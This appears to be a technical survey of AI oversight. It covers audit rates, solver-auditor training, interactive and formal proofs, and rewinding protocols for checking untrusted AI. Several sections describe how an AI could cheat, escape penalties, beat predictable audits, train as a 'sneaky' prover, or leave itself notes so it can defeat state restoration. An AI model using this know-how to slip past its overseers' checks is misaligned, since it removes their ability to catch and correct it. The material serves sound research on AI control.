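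In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) calculate how often to audit each possible report. Their main example is people claiming welfare benefits. The agency commits to its audit rates, and the claimants then choose whichever equilibrium is worst for the agency. In one case, half the claimants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming the higher payment is 4. If the agency audits a fraction a of the higher claims, someone entitled to 1 gets 2 − 4a on average by lying, so lying pays when a is less than a quarter. At exactly a quarter, honesty and lying pay equally, and the agency's worst-case utility is 0.25. Just above a quarter, it jumps to almost 1.875. An overseer should therefore audit slightly more often than the rate at which honesty and lying pay equally.

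The general solution has the same kind of threshold. Everyone entitled to more than a certain amount tells the truth, and everyone entitled to less claims whichever higher payment is most profitable to fake. Das and colleagues give an algorithm that finds audit rates as close to the best as desired, in time proportional to the square of the number of possible reports. If the mix of claimants is unknown and keeps changing, a learning version of the algorithm does almost as well, on average over many rounds, as the best fixed rates chosen in hindsight. The best policy doesn't always make everyone honest. In a simulation where most people were entitled to the highest payment, it let everyone claim that payment.

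They also prove that a larger penalty can only help the agency, the opposite of what the inspection game suggests. The results differ because the agency here can commit to an audit rate. If it doubles the penalty, it can halve that rate, which saves money and leaves everyone's incentives the same. Adjusting the audit rates to the pattern of claims gives no further advantage, provided penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments.

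Das and colleagues also show that an overseer may need more audit capacity than it normally uses. With 1,000 claimants in the example above, honest behaviour produces 500 higher claims, and auditing a quarter of them takes 125 audits. But if the agency can do at most 250 audits, there is another equilibrium in which everyone claims the higher payment, because the audits are too few to deter false claims among 1,000. The model assumes that audits always detect a false report and that no single claimant affects the overall pattern of claims. Thousands of copies of one AI model could violate the second assumption by changing their behaviour together.

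### Training a solver and an auditor

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the inspection game to training. One model, the solver, answers questions, and another, the auditor, decides whether to challenge the answers. In equilibrium, the solver's rewards determine how often the auditor challenges, and the auditor's rewards determine how often the solver misbehaves. Since learning doesn't generally settle at this equilibrium, the paper proposes changing the rewards as the models adapt.

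In the experiment, both models started as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model. The solver either wrote a program or declined the task. The auditor either wrote one test that a faulty program should fail or stayed silent. In each of 80 rounds, a controller chose one of eight reward schemes, trained first the solver and then the auditor, and used the results to guide its next choice. Wrong programs fell from 61.9% of the solver's outputs to 28.6%. They stayed near 60% under two fixed reward schemes and ended at 62.2% when the researchers trained the solver alone. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the figure was 57% with the controller and 84% with the simpler fixed scheme.

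Much of the improvement came from declining tasks, and on LiveCodeBench the adaptively trained solver solved fewer problems overall than the solver trained with the simpler fixed scheme. It was more likely to decline tasks it would fail. When the researchers forced it to attempt every task in their main test set, it failed 86% of those it would have declined, compared with 58% of all tasks. But they ran each method only once and used the benchmarks' own tests to determine which programs were right, so the results are weak evidence about work that tests can't check.

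Under the other fixed scheme, the auditor stayed silent 99.7% of the time at one point in training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to right answers becoming so common that auditing was no longer rewarding. That can't be the whole explanation, since about 60% of the solver's outputs on held-out tasks were still wrong. The rewards suggest a more direct cause. The auditor gained 1 point for a catch, lost 1 for a false alarm and lost 2 for an invalid test, but there was no penalty for staying silent about a wrong program.

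One proposal, not yet tested, uses hidden random reviews to keep an auditor model working. A more expensive judge, such as a person or a debate, examines every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. The random selection happens after the answer and the flag are final, and neither the auditor nor the model that gave the answer knows the result in advance. If the judge finds an error the auditor missed, both models can lose reward.

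The share of answers reviewed at random matters most if the auditor stops flagging any. Suppose the judge condemns 80% of the wrong answers it reviews and 10% of the right ones, and the solver gains 1 from a wrong answer but loses 10 if an answer is condemned. When an answer is reviewed, the solver's expected penalty is 10 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 7 higher if the answer is wrong than if it is right, so the judge has to review at least one answer in seven to deter wrong answers. Reviewing 5% would still expose some errors, but it wouldn't deter the solver. It would also give a noisy estimate of how often the solver is wrong, because each reviewed answer would represent twenty.

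### What counts as a penalty

Agarwal and colleagues say that a model has an incentive to do something only if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely. In this sense, a penalty is a low reward that adjusts the model's weights, and it can work even if the model never thinks about rewards. But the penalty can have an effect only after the model cheats and an audit detects it.

This makes rare, severe penalties worse for training than the deterrence condition implies. With perfect detection, auditing 15% of tasks with a penalty of 9 and auditing 1.5% with a penalty of 99 both give cheating an average payoff of −0.5. A model that learns from experience would respond differently to these two policies, unlike an agent that calculates averages. If the model cheats 50 times, the chance that it escapes every audit is 0.03% under the first policy and 47% under the second, and in that case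 training has only rewarded cheating. Larger penalties may also have less effect than their size suggests. Agarwal and colleagues' method compares eight answers to the same prompt and rescales their rewards. In the standard version, if seven answers earn the same reward and the eighth incurs a penalty, the rescaled penalty is the same whether the original was 9 or 99.

The threat of retraining or shutdown may make an agent behave well before the first audit, but only if the agent wants to avoid that outcome and believes detection is likely. Once a model's weights are fixed, a penalty can influence it only through the agent's expectation of it or through information the agent receives while working. The overseer can't easily calculate the audit rate needed to deter such an agent, because nobody sets its g or L directly. An agent that can predict audits must also be deterred separately on each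 kind of task, so an average audit rate of 10% won't deter cheating on tasks that the overseer never audits.

### Gains larger than any penalty

A fixed penalty of 9 requires more auditing as the gain from cheating grows. The last column of the table covers irreversible acts, where the AI is penalized but keeps the gain, so the condition becomes a ≥ g/(dL).

| Gain | Audits detect all cheating | Audits detect half | Audits detect all, but the AI keeps the gain |
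|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 11% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| 9 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 91 | 91% | impossible | impossible |

The formal models mostly exclude cases where no amount of auditing can deter misbehaviour. Das and colleagues assume that the penalty is at least as large as the payment. Von Stengel considers a thief who steals nuclear material in stages and gains most from the theft that completes a bomb, but his model makes the penalty grow in proportion to the gain. Agarwal and colleagues include cases where misbehaviour is worth more to the solver than the reward it loses when an audit exposes it. In those cases, the solver misbehaves even if the auditor checks every answer.

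A developer can delete or retrain an AI but can't increase the penalty without limit, and an AI that escapes the developer's control may avoid the penalty. The overseer therefore has to check every action that could allow such an escape before it takes effect, and safety depends on detecting harmful actions instead of deterring them. If the checks detect 90% of harmful actions, one attempt in ten will still succeed.

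## Proofs that are cheap to check

A check that misses one harmful action in ten protects poorly against an AI that needs to succeed only once. For some kinds of work, an overseer can reduce the chance of a miss to less than one in a million with far less effort than the work took, however capable or dishonest the AI is. A simple example is a test for matrix multiplication that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s.

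### Testing a matrix product

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns by the schoolbook method takes about n³ steps. Suppose matrix A has rows (2, 3) and (1, 4), and matrix B has rows (1, 2) and (5, 1). An AI claims that their product is C, with rows (17, 7) and (21, 8), but the last entry should be 6.

The overseer picks a random list of 0s and 1s, r, and multiplies B by r, then A by the result. If C is the true product, this must equal C times r. With two columns there are four possible lists:

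| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (17, 21) | (17, 21) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (7, 6) | (7, 8) | Error found |
| (1, 1) | (24, 27) | (24, 29) | Error found |

A wrong product passes at most half the time. If C is wrong, the difference between C and the true product has at least one column that isn't all zeros. We can pair the possible lists so that the two in each pair differ only in the position matching that column. Their comparison results then differ by that column, so at most one of the two lists can let C pass.

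A wrong product therefore has at most a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of passing twenty tests. Each test takes about 3n² steps. For matrices with 10,000 rows, twenty tests take 6 billion steps, while the multiplication takes a trillion. No check this reliable can be much faster, because a single wrong entry could be anywhere in C, so the overseer has to read nearly all n² entries.

A true product always passes and a wrong one passes at most half the time, so each pass supplies at least one bit of evidence. That bound holds for every wrong product, and the overseer draws a fresh list r for each check, so no error can systematically escape the checks. The AI must commit to C before it learns r, because otherwise it could tailor an error to the test. Even then, an AI that could submit a million different wrong products would have a good chance of getting one through twenty tests, if each product passed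 each test half the time.

A single test is enough if the entries of r are drawn from a million values instead of two, because among a million choices of r that differ only in the critical position, at most one fails to reveal the error.

### Checking a sum one variable at a time

The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised around 1990, applies the same idea to much larger calculations. Suppose an AI claims that the polynomial

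g(x, y, z) = xy + 2yz + 3xz

adds up to 12 over all eight ways of setting x, y and z to 0 or 1. Both sides calculate modulo 101, which means that numbers start again at 0 after 100.

1. The AI leaves x open, adds up the four cases for y and z, and sends the result, 8x + 2. The overseer checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 2 and 10, add up to 12. The overseer then picks a random x from 0 to 100, say 5. Since 8 × 5 + 2 = 42, the AI is now committed to the claim that the four cases with x = 5 add up to 42.
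2. The AI leaves y open, adds up the two cases for z, and sends 12y + 15. The values at 0 and 1 are 15 and 27, which add up to 42. The overseer picks y = 7, which gives 99.
3. The AI sends 29z + 35. The values at 0 and 1 are 35 and 64, which add up to 99. The overseer picks z = 2, which gives 93.
4. The overseer calculates g(5, 7, 2) = 35 + 28 + 30 = 93 and accepts.

Now suppose the AI claims that the total is 13. It can't send 8x + 2, whose two values add up to 12, so it has to send something else, such as 9x + 2. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet at x = 0. Unless the overseer happens to pick 0, the AI has to defend another false claim. If the overseer picks 5, for example, the AI has to argue that the remaining cases add up to 47, when they actually add up to 42. Each later round gives the AI one more chance of a lucky pick, and in the last step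 the overseer calculates the true value directly. The chance that the overseer accepts the false claim is at most 3/101, or about 3%.

The general bound comes from the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. If a polynomial of degree d isn't zero everywhere, its value at a random point is zero with probability at most d/q, where q is the number of values each variable can take. Applying this to the difference between the true polynomial and the false one in each round gives a total chance of at most

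vd/q

for v variables with degree at most d in each. With 30 variables, degree 3 and a prime near 2^61 in place of 101, that is less than one in 10 quadrillion.

The protocol saves the overseer no work on a sum of eight terms. With 30 variables, the sum has about a billion terms, which the AI still has to add up, but the overseer only has to read 30 short polynomials and calculate g once.

Many questions can be turned into sums. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes x × y, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A logical formula becomes a polynomial that equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so adding up the polynomial's values over every setting of its variables to 0 or 1 counts the formula's solutions. The overseer must have the formula, because the last step evaluates the polynomial at numbers such as 5 and 7, which aren't truth values.

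### What the general theorems promise

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Solving them may still take exponential time. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A full list of winning replies to every line of play would be far too long to read.

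IP is the class of problems whose answers a prover can establish to a polynomial-time verifier through an interactive proof. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) explains that interaction and randomness let such a verifier check some claims that have no known short written proof. Adi Shamir built on the sum-check protocol to prove that IP = PSPACE, a result that *State of the Art Report* (2023) dates to 1992. An overseer could therefore check the claim about Hex in polynomial time. The equality also means that a single prover can't establish answers to problems outside PSPACE in this way.

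As Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), a prover can encode any solution that is checkable in polynomial time as a written proof from which a verifier learns something useful by reading three randomly chosen bits. In the best versions, a false claim passes a three-bit test only slightly more than half the time, so repeating the test until the verifier has read a little over 60 bits lowers the chance to about one in a million. Three bits of an ordinary proof would reveal almost nothing, since the only mistake might be on one line, but the encoding spreads any error across the whole text.

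The honest prover in Shamir's theorem may need exponential time, which no real AI has. Doubly-efficient interactive proofs avoid this problem. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues write in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024) that the first general protocols, from 2008, cover calculations that many processors could share and finish quickly. Later protocols cover polynomial-time calculations that use little memory, and they need only a fixed number of rounds. According to *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014), the prover in protocols like those from 2008 may take longer than the calculation itself by only a constant or logarithmic factor.

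| Result | Claims it covers | Prover's work | Overseer's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP = PSPACE | Answers computable with polynomial memory | Possibly exponential time | Polynomial time |
| PCP theorem | Claims with a solution that a computer can check in polynomial time | Finding the solution and encoding it at greater length | Reading the claim, plus three bits of the proof per test |
| Doubly-efficient proofs | Polynomial-time calculations that are highly parallel or use little memory | Polynomial time | Time nearly proportional to the input size |

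The PCP theorem assumes that the prover can't alter the proof after learning which bits the verifier will read. Cryptography can enforce this, and it underlies the short proofs known as SNARKs, which Chen and colleagues describe as already in wide practical use. But soundness then holds only against cheating provers with realistic computing power.

A related technique proves which model produced an output. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) calls this a "proof of inference". It would stop a supplier from secretly substituting a cheaper model, but it doesn't prove that the output is correct.

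### Models that prove their answers

Amit and colleagues train what they call self-proving models, which give an answer and then prove it to a fixed checking program. Their test task was finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 252 and 198 the answer is 18, and the proof is the pair of numbers 4 and −5, because

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18

A checker can confirm that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 by verifying that 18 divides both numbers and that 18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198. The equation shows that any number dividing both 252 and 198 must also divide 18, so no common divisor is larger. A wrong answer would fail at least one of these checks. For example, 9 divides both numbers but isn't a sum of integer multiples of them, while 36 is such a sum but doesn't divide 198.

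The researchers trained a small language model with 6.3 million parameters and tested it on 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The checker never accepts a wrong answer, whichever model produced it and however unusual the input. The model's ability to supply a proof, however, holds only on average, so the share of proved answers may fall sharply if users start asking different questions.

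A missing proof is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. For the model that proved 60.3% of its answers, about 97% of the unproved ones were also right, and for the best model, about 65% were. An overseer who discards every unproved answer therefore loses many correct ones.

Self-proving models also make accuracy easier to measure. If the checker accepts a model's proofs for a share β of its answers, and accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, the model is right at least β − s of the time. The overseer can estimate β by counting how often the checker accepts, without anyone labelling the answers.

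The main drawback is that each kind of task needs its own checker and, with current methods, its own model. Learning from rewards was also slow, taking four million training iterations compared with 100,000 for learning from proofs with intermediate steps. Amit and colleagues regard the widely used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as an implementation of their reward method. But using a checker in training doesn't guarantee that later answers are correct, so a user who wants that guarantee has to run the checker on each answer.

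### Learning to be checkable

Most tasks have no such checker, so other researchers train the verifier as well. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with GPT-4-family models and grade-school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They prompted one model, the prover, to play two roles. In the "helpful" role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that a small verifier rated as likely to be correct. In the "sneaky" role, it was rewarded for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated the same way. In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds and then trained the prover against it.

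The researchers also trained a model only to get answers right. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became hard to follow, and people given 45 seconds to judge each one became slower and less accurate. In the prover–verifier game, people got better at judging the helpful solutions as training went on. Their accuracy on the sneaky ones fell, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The helpful model was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a gap that researchers call the legibility tax.

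The game worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of an idealised version of the game corresponds to perfect completeness and soundness. The proof assumes the prover can use any strategy, and real training may never reach the equilibrium, so they also tested the verifiers by training new sneaky provers against them. After the first round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted every such attack within the 8,000 training steps allowed, but smaller ones remained vulnerable for longer. The tests measured average performance against the attacks the researchers tried, so they don't guarantee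 anything about an individual answer.

Later work has tried to avoid the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the solver unchanged and trains a second model to rewrite its solution in a checkable form with the same answer. Other researchers skip the training and use existing language models as prover and verifier. *Trust but Verify* (2026) acknowledges that the formal guarantees of interactive proofs don't apply to this setup, and instead measures whether the verifier's verdict separates reliable answers from those a system should withhold.

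### Formal proof in practice

Formal proof is the most developed way to get a guarantee for each answer. In Lean, a small program called the kernel mechanically checks that each step follows from the rules, even if finding the proof took great ingenuity.

Checking a proof can take much less work than writing it, as a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof in Lean in 11 days, generating about six billion tokens. People wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and gave occasional advice about priorities. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives the time for a complete build, which checks the proof, as just under six hours on 96 processor cores. When Andrew Wiles presented his original proof in 1993, several mathematicians worked on it for two months before one of them asked the question that exposed a serious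 gap.

The team checked the proof in several ways. The platform where the agents worked had compiled each theorem separately, so the researchers recompiled all 29,511 of them and then built the whole proof as one project. One outside tool confirmed that the proved statement matched a reference version and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Another, an independent version of the kernel written in a different programming language, also accepted the whole proof. These precautions matter because the overseer has to trust the checker and its axioms. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a since-fixed bug that made Lean appear to accept a bogus proof, although a list of the axioms used revealed an extra one.

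During the proof, the agents reviewed one another's intermediate statements and still made mistakes. One agent approved a lemma that another then showed to be false by calculating a case the first had only argued about. Such a lemma could have wasted days of work, but Lean would have rejected any proof of it. A badly chosen definition in the middle of the argument could not weaken the result either, because the same build derives the theorem as stated in Mathlib, the main community library for Lean.

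The final statement has no such protection. Fermat's Last Theorem is an easy case because anyone who knows what a power is can read it. No positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, is much harder to state. Scientific American puts the human proof at some 15,000 pages, in hundreds of journal articles by more than 100 authors.

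The classification of finite simple groups (CFSG) is a theorem that places every finite simple group either in one of several infinite families or among 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. To know what a Lean proof of the theorem establishes, someone has to judge whether the definitions of all these groups are right. Van Doorn's *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (2019) states the theorem in Lean without proving it, and defines most of the sporadic groups by explicit lists of generators and rules.

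Some mistakes in the definitions would show up during the proof. If the definition of a sporadic group were so narrow that it excluded the actual group, the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. A definition that was too broad would be more dangerous. If the definition of one family accidentally included every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a short proof of it even though the theorem no longer classified the groups.

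When an AI writes the formal statement, it can make a mistake there as well as in the proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how researchers give AxiomProver, a tool from the startup Axiom, a problem in ordinary language. The model translates it into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker verifies every step. If the translation is wrong, the checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. On Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers, the organisers review each new problem before accepting it, but a program checks the solutions.

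### What it costs to prove software correct

Engineers can use the same method on software. They write a specification, which is an exact description of what a program must do, and then prove that the program meets it. The proof is easy to check but can take a lot of work to produce.

One proposal is that developers of AI systems that write verified software should report the software's verification burden, which is the effort of proving a program correct divided by the effort of writing it with ordinary testing. If an agent uses 100 tokens to write a function and 1,000 to prove it correct, the burden is 10. The best-known human figure comes from seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose code took about 4 person-years and whose proofs took about 20, for a burden of about 5. Estimates for AI agents are still mostly guesswork, and the ratio probably varies at least tenfold between kinds of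 software.

The ratio matters most when the overseer has to produce the proof. Many plans for supervising untrusted AI assume that the overseer has less computing power than the AI, but with a burden of 5 the overseer would need five times as much as the AI used to write the program. If the AI has to supply the proof with its code, the overseer only has to run the checker. High burdens may then be acceptable for small, critical components, such as the barrier that confines an AI to a test environment.

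Proofs also need maintenance. After Anthropic's proof was complete, an upgrade to newer versions of Lean and Mathlib changed 26% of its files, and 19% of them needed individual repair. Software, unlike Fermat's theorem, changes often, so a reported burden should include the work of repairing proofs as well as writing them.

### Tasks without an exact definition

All these guarantees require someone to write the task as an exact computation. An overseer can do that for a matrix product, and often for a sorting program or a cryptographic protocol. A specification can also capture part of a larger task, such as the requirement that a payment system never charges a customer twice.

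Nobody can specify a good contract or a good research plan this exactly. An AI could prove that a contract contains every clause on a checklist, but a lawyer would still have to judge whether those clauses are enough. Putting the lawyer's judgement inside the computation as an oracle doesn't help, because the general theorems can then fail. The sum-check protocol, for instance, requires the value of a formula at points other than true and false, and a lawyer can only answer yes or no.

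## Checking one AI when the answer depends on human judgement

Suppose a contract has three optional clauses, and an AI claims that a certain lawyer would approve exactly five of the eight possible versions. To finish the sum-check protocol, the overseer would need the lawyer's answer at a random point such as (5, 7, 2). But the lawyer can only judge versions in which each clause is absent (0) or present (1), and nobody knows what it would mean for a clause to be "5". A polynomial that matches the lawyer's verdicts on all eight versions does have a value at (5, 7, 2), but that value is a weighted sum of the eight verdicts with no zero weights, so the overseer would need every verdict to calculate it. With 30 optional clauses, the overseer would need about a billion verdicts, as many as it would need to check the claim without the protocol.

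Theorists model human judgement as an oracle because nobody can write down the rule behind it. The model is idealised because an oracle, unlike real people, always gives the same answer to the same question. An oracle can also stand for a measurement. In an example from *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, an AI designs a drug molecule, and the oracle is the laboratory test that measures the molecule's properties.

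A theorem about proof systems relativises if it still holds whichever oracle all parties can consult. Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, doesn't relativise, because when the oracle's answers are random, some problems that a computer could solve with polynomial memory and access to the oracle have no interactive proof with a single prover. The theorem's counterpart for two competing provers does relativise, and Chen and colleagues say that this drove researchers to study debate.

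AISI's alignment team has a rule of thumb that an interactive-proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The rule is meant for cases where the verifier is something like a person. If an exact checker exists, as it does for the greatest common divisors in Amit and colleagues' experiment, other methods work. The team also accepts that somebody may find a safety application that breaks the rule, which it thinks could be good news because methods that don't relativise are often stronger. Relativising is also not enough to make a result useful, because a single oracle shared by everyone represents the limits of human intuition but not the limits of what an AI can work out or explain.

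### Why one AI can't always save the overseer work

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that, for some computations with a random oracle, a verifier with a single untrusted prover must still ask the oracle a large share of the questions. For example, suppose an AI claims that the answer is yes to an even number of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Suppose also that some protocol always convinces the overseer when this is true, and that the overseer never puts more than 100 of the questions to the oracle.

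Changing the oracle's answer to one randomly chosen question makes the claim false. A dishonest AI can run the honest AI's program and feed it the old answer to that question, so it sends the same messages as before. The overseer can notice the change only by asking the oracle that question, which it does at most 10% of the time, so it accepts the false claim at least 90% of the time.

An overseer who accepts true claims with probability at least c and false ones with probability at most s must ask at least (c − s) × t of the t questions. If c is 2/3 and s is 1/3, that is a third of them. More rounds of conversation don't reduce this number. The dishonest AI does hardly any more computation than an honest one, so the result holds even if the overseer only needs protection against AIs with limited computing power.

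Barbara and colleagues also considered claims that a solution exists, such as that some molecule passes a long series of tests. If the test results are random, the AI can't compress its evidence, so the length of its messages has to grow at least in proportion to the number of tests, even if the overseer can ask many more questions than that.

These theorems assume that the oracle is unpredictable. Human judgement is more predictable, since a lawyer who approves one clause will probably approve a nearly identical one. The theorems therefore rule out a method that works for every oracle, but not methods that make a further assumption. Debate assumes that one of two AIs is honest. Other methods assume that the computation tolerates some wrong answers, that the oracle has a convenient mathematical structure, or that someone trustworthy signs its answers.

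The signing method comes from *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*. The oracle attaches a digital signature to each answer, and the AI proves that it holds a validly signed answer to every question in the computation. The overseer can verify the signatures without asking the oracle anything. Signing is easy for a database, but a lawyer would still have to answer all 1,000 questions personally, because an AI's prediction of what the lawyer would say would not have the lawyer's signature.

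### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if changing up to a share ε of the oracle's answers never changes the output. Suppose a majority vote decides a question, and 650 of 1,000 judgements are yes. Overturning the result would take 150 changed judgements, so it can withstand 149 changes, or 14.9% of the total. But changing any one judgement changes whether the claim about an even number of yeses is true.

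The definition covers every possible input, and a majority vote doesn't meet it because some votes are close. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) requires robustness only for the input at hand. This weaker requirement allows many more tasks, but the overseer then needs a reason to believe that this particular vote wasn't close.

Robustness is harder to achieve when later questions depend on earlier answers. An engineer might first ask an AI whether a fault is electrical or mechanical, then ask a hundred questions about whichever the AI says it is. If the first answer is false, the engineer asks the wrong hundred questions, and a dishonest AI can answer all of them truthfully. The formal definition counts this as a single wrong answer, so the investigation has almost no robustness if that answer can change the conclusion.

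When a computation is robust, the impossibility argument fails, because changing one answer isn't enough to make the output false. A dishonest AI would need more than a share ε of the answers in its record to be wrong. The probability that q random checks miss every wrong answer is then at most (1 − ε)^q, the same formula as for failure rates. If ε is 5%, 90 checks bring this probability below 1%, whether the computation uses ten thousand oracle answers or ten million.

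Spot checks work only if the AI cannot change its record after it learns which answers the overseer will check. The overseer must also be able to confirm, without repeating the computation, that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output.

### The protocols of Chen, Kalai and Xi

Chen and colleagues' simplest protocol for robust computations uses cryptography to meet both conditions.

1. The AI runs the whole computation and records every question to the oracle with its answer. It sends the overseer a hash of the record, which is a short code that works like a fingerprint. The AI can later reveal any single entry and prove that it belongs to the record with that hash.
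2. The AI proves that it knows a record with that hash, and that the computation, given those answers, asks those questions and produces the claimed output. Because the answers are already written down, this is an ordinary computation without an oracle, and existing short proofs can handle it.
3. The overseer picks 2/ε entries at random, and the AI reveals them.
4. The overseer puts those questions to the oracle and accepts if every answer matches.

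If ε is 5%, the overseer asks 40 questions and has at most a 1/e² chance, or about 14%, of missing every wrong answer. Asking 140 questions brings that chance below one in a thousand. The remaining risk is that the AI breaks the cryptography.

The researchers also give protocols that don't rely on cryptography and are sound even if the AI has unlimited computing power. The overseer uses a type of proof that reads only a few entries of the record and is guaranteed to work only if the record is far from any valid one. Robustness guarantees this distance when the claim is false. However, the AI holds the record and could make up entries to suit each request. If no question depends on an earlier answer, the AI can prove separately that it derived the requested questions correctly from the input. If questions do depend on earlier answers, the AI could choose among several slightly altered records.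 To prevent this, it first sends a checksum for each level of questions, long enough that only one record close to the correct one can match. The overseer then works back through the levels, using one proof for each.

The table omits constant and logarithmic factors. The input has length n, and the computation makes ℓ oracle queries in d levels, where the queries in each level can depend on the answers to queries in earlier levels. D is the length of the longest chain of steps in the computation. In the protocols without cryptography, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 2^(−σ).

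| Protocol | Questions the overseer asks the oracle | Overseer's computing time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, one level, no cryptography | σ/ε | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | D |
| Robust, d levels, no cryptography | σd/ε | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
| Robust, with cryptography | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | a fixed number |
| Low-degree oracle, with cryptography | 1 | n | log n |

Without cryptography, the overseer's computing time includes the term εℓD. For a fixed ε, this term grows in proportion to the number of questions, so the protocol reduces the number of human judgements needed but may save little computing time. The overseer can reduce this term by asking for more human judgements. For example, treating a computation that is 5% robust as only 0.1% robust makes the term fifty times smaller, but the overseer has to ask fifty times as many questions.

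The last row of the table doesn't require robustness. It applies if the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, so that it has meaningful values at points that aren't real questions. The AI commits to two polynomials, G and F. The values of G at 1, 2, 3 and so on are the questions, and the values of F at the same points are the answers. The AI also proves that the computation produces the claimed output with these questions and answers. If the answers are right, F(u) equals the oracle's answer to G(u) at every point u. The overseer checks this at one random u by asking the oracle the single question G(u). If F is wrong anywhere, it is wrong at almost every point, by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma from the sum-check protocol.

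Any database can be converted into such a polynomial, but a trusted party must then calculate the polynomial's value at the random point. A person can't give a judgement at such a point, for the same reason that the lawyer couldn't evaluate the contract at (5, 7, 2). Chen and colleagues describe the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn, which might eventually include some kinds of human judgement.

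### Restoring the AI to an earlier state

Guan and colleagues replace the cryptography with the overseer's ability to save an AI model's complete state and restore it later. Whoever controls the machine running the model can do this because the model is a program, but overseers rarely have this power over people. Guan and colleagues call a proof that uses this ability a rewindable interactive proof.

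Suppose the overseer saves the AI's state just after the AI completes its record. The overseer asks for entry 17, restores the saved state, and then asks for entry 402. The AI has no memory of the first request when it answers the second, so it can't tailor entry 402 to fit what it said about entry 17. Its reply to every possible request was settled when the overseer saved the state, provided that state includes any random numbers the AI will use.

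The guarantee fails if the AI can store information that survives a restart. An agent that can write to a file or a website could leave itself a list of the requests so far and read it after each restart. Many useful agents work with files and websites, so the overseer would have to question them in a sealed environment. If the AI consults a lawyer who remembers its earlier questions, the lawyer's replies might also reveal what happened before the restart. The formal model excludes this possibility because an oracle's answers don't depend on earlier questions.

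In the protocol, the AI keeps an encoded copy of the whole computation, including its intermediate values and the oracle's answers. As in the PCP theorem, the encoding lets the overseer test the copy by reading only a few positions. The overseer then recovers about 1.8/ε randomly chosen questions and their answers from the copy, and asks the oracle the same questions. In one run, the overseer accepts a false claim at most a third of the time, and can repeat the run from the AI's initial state.

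After processing the description of the computation once, the overseer needs time roughly proportional to the length of the input and output plus 1/ε, however large the computation is. The AI's work is proportional to the size of the computation. Soundness holds even if the AI has unlimited computing power, provided the overseer can restore its state.

Guan and colleagues also argue that advances in AI make it less wise to rely on unproven cryptographic assumptions. They cite AI-discovered results from October 2026, still under review, that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. They also cite a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that works if those results are correct. Chen and colleagues' protocols rest on different assumptions, but an overseer might reasonably hesitate to supervise a very capable AI with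 a method that fails if the AI can break its cryptography.

### A test with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested how much work their protocol takes on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier that is given only six pixels of an image and identifies the right digit 59.4% of the time. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels and accepted a proposed digit if more than half of the results supported it. The number of sets ranged from 256 to 2^26, or about 67 million. The researchers ran the protocol on 50 images, with slightly fewer for the two largest computations, and capped the chance of accepting a false claim at 2^(−40), about one in a trillion.

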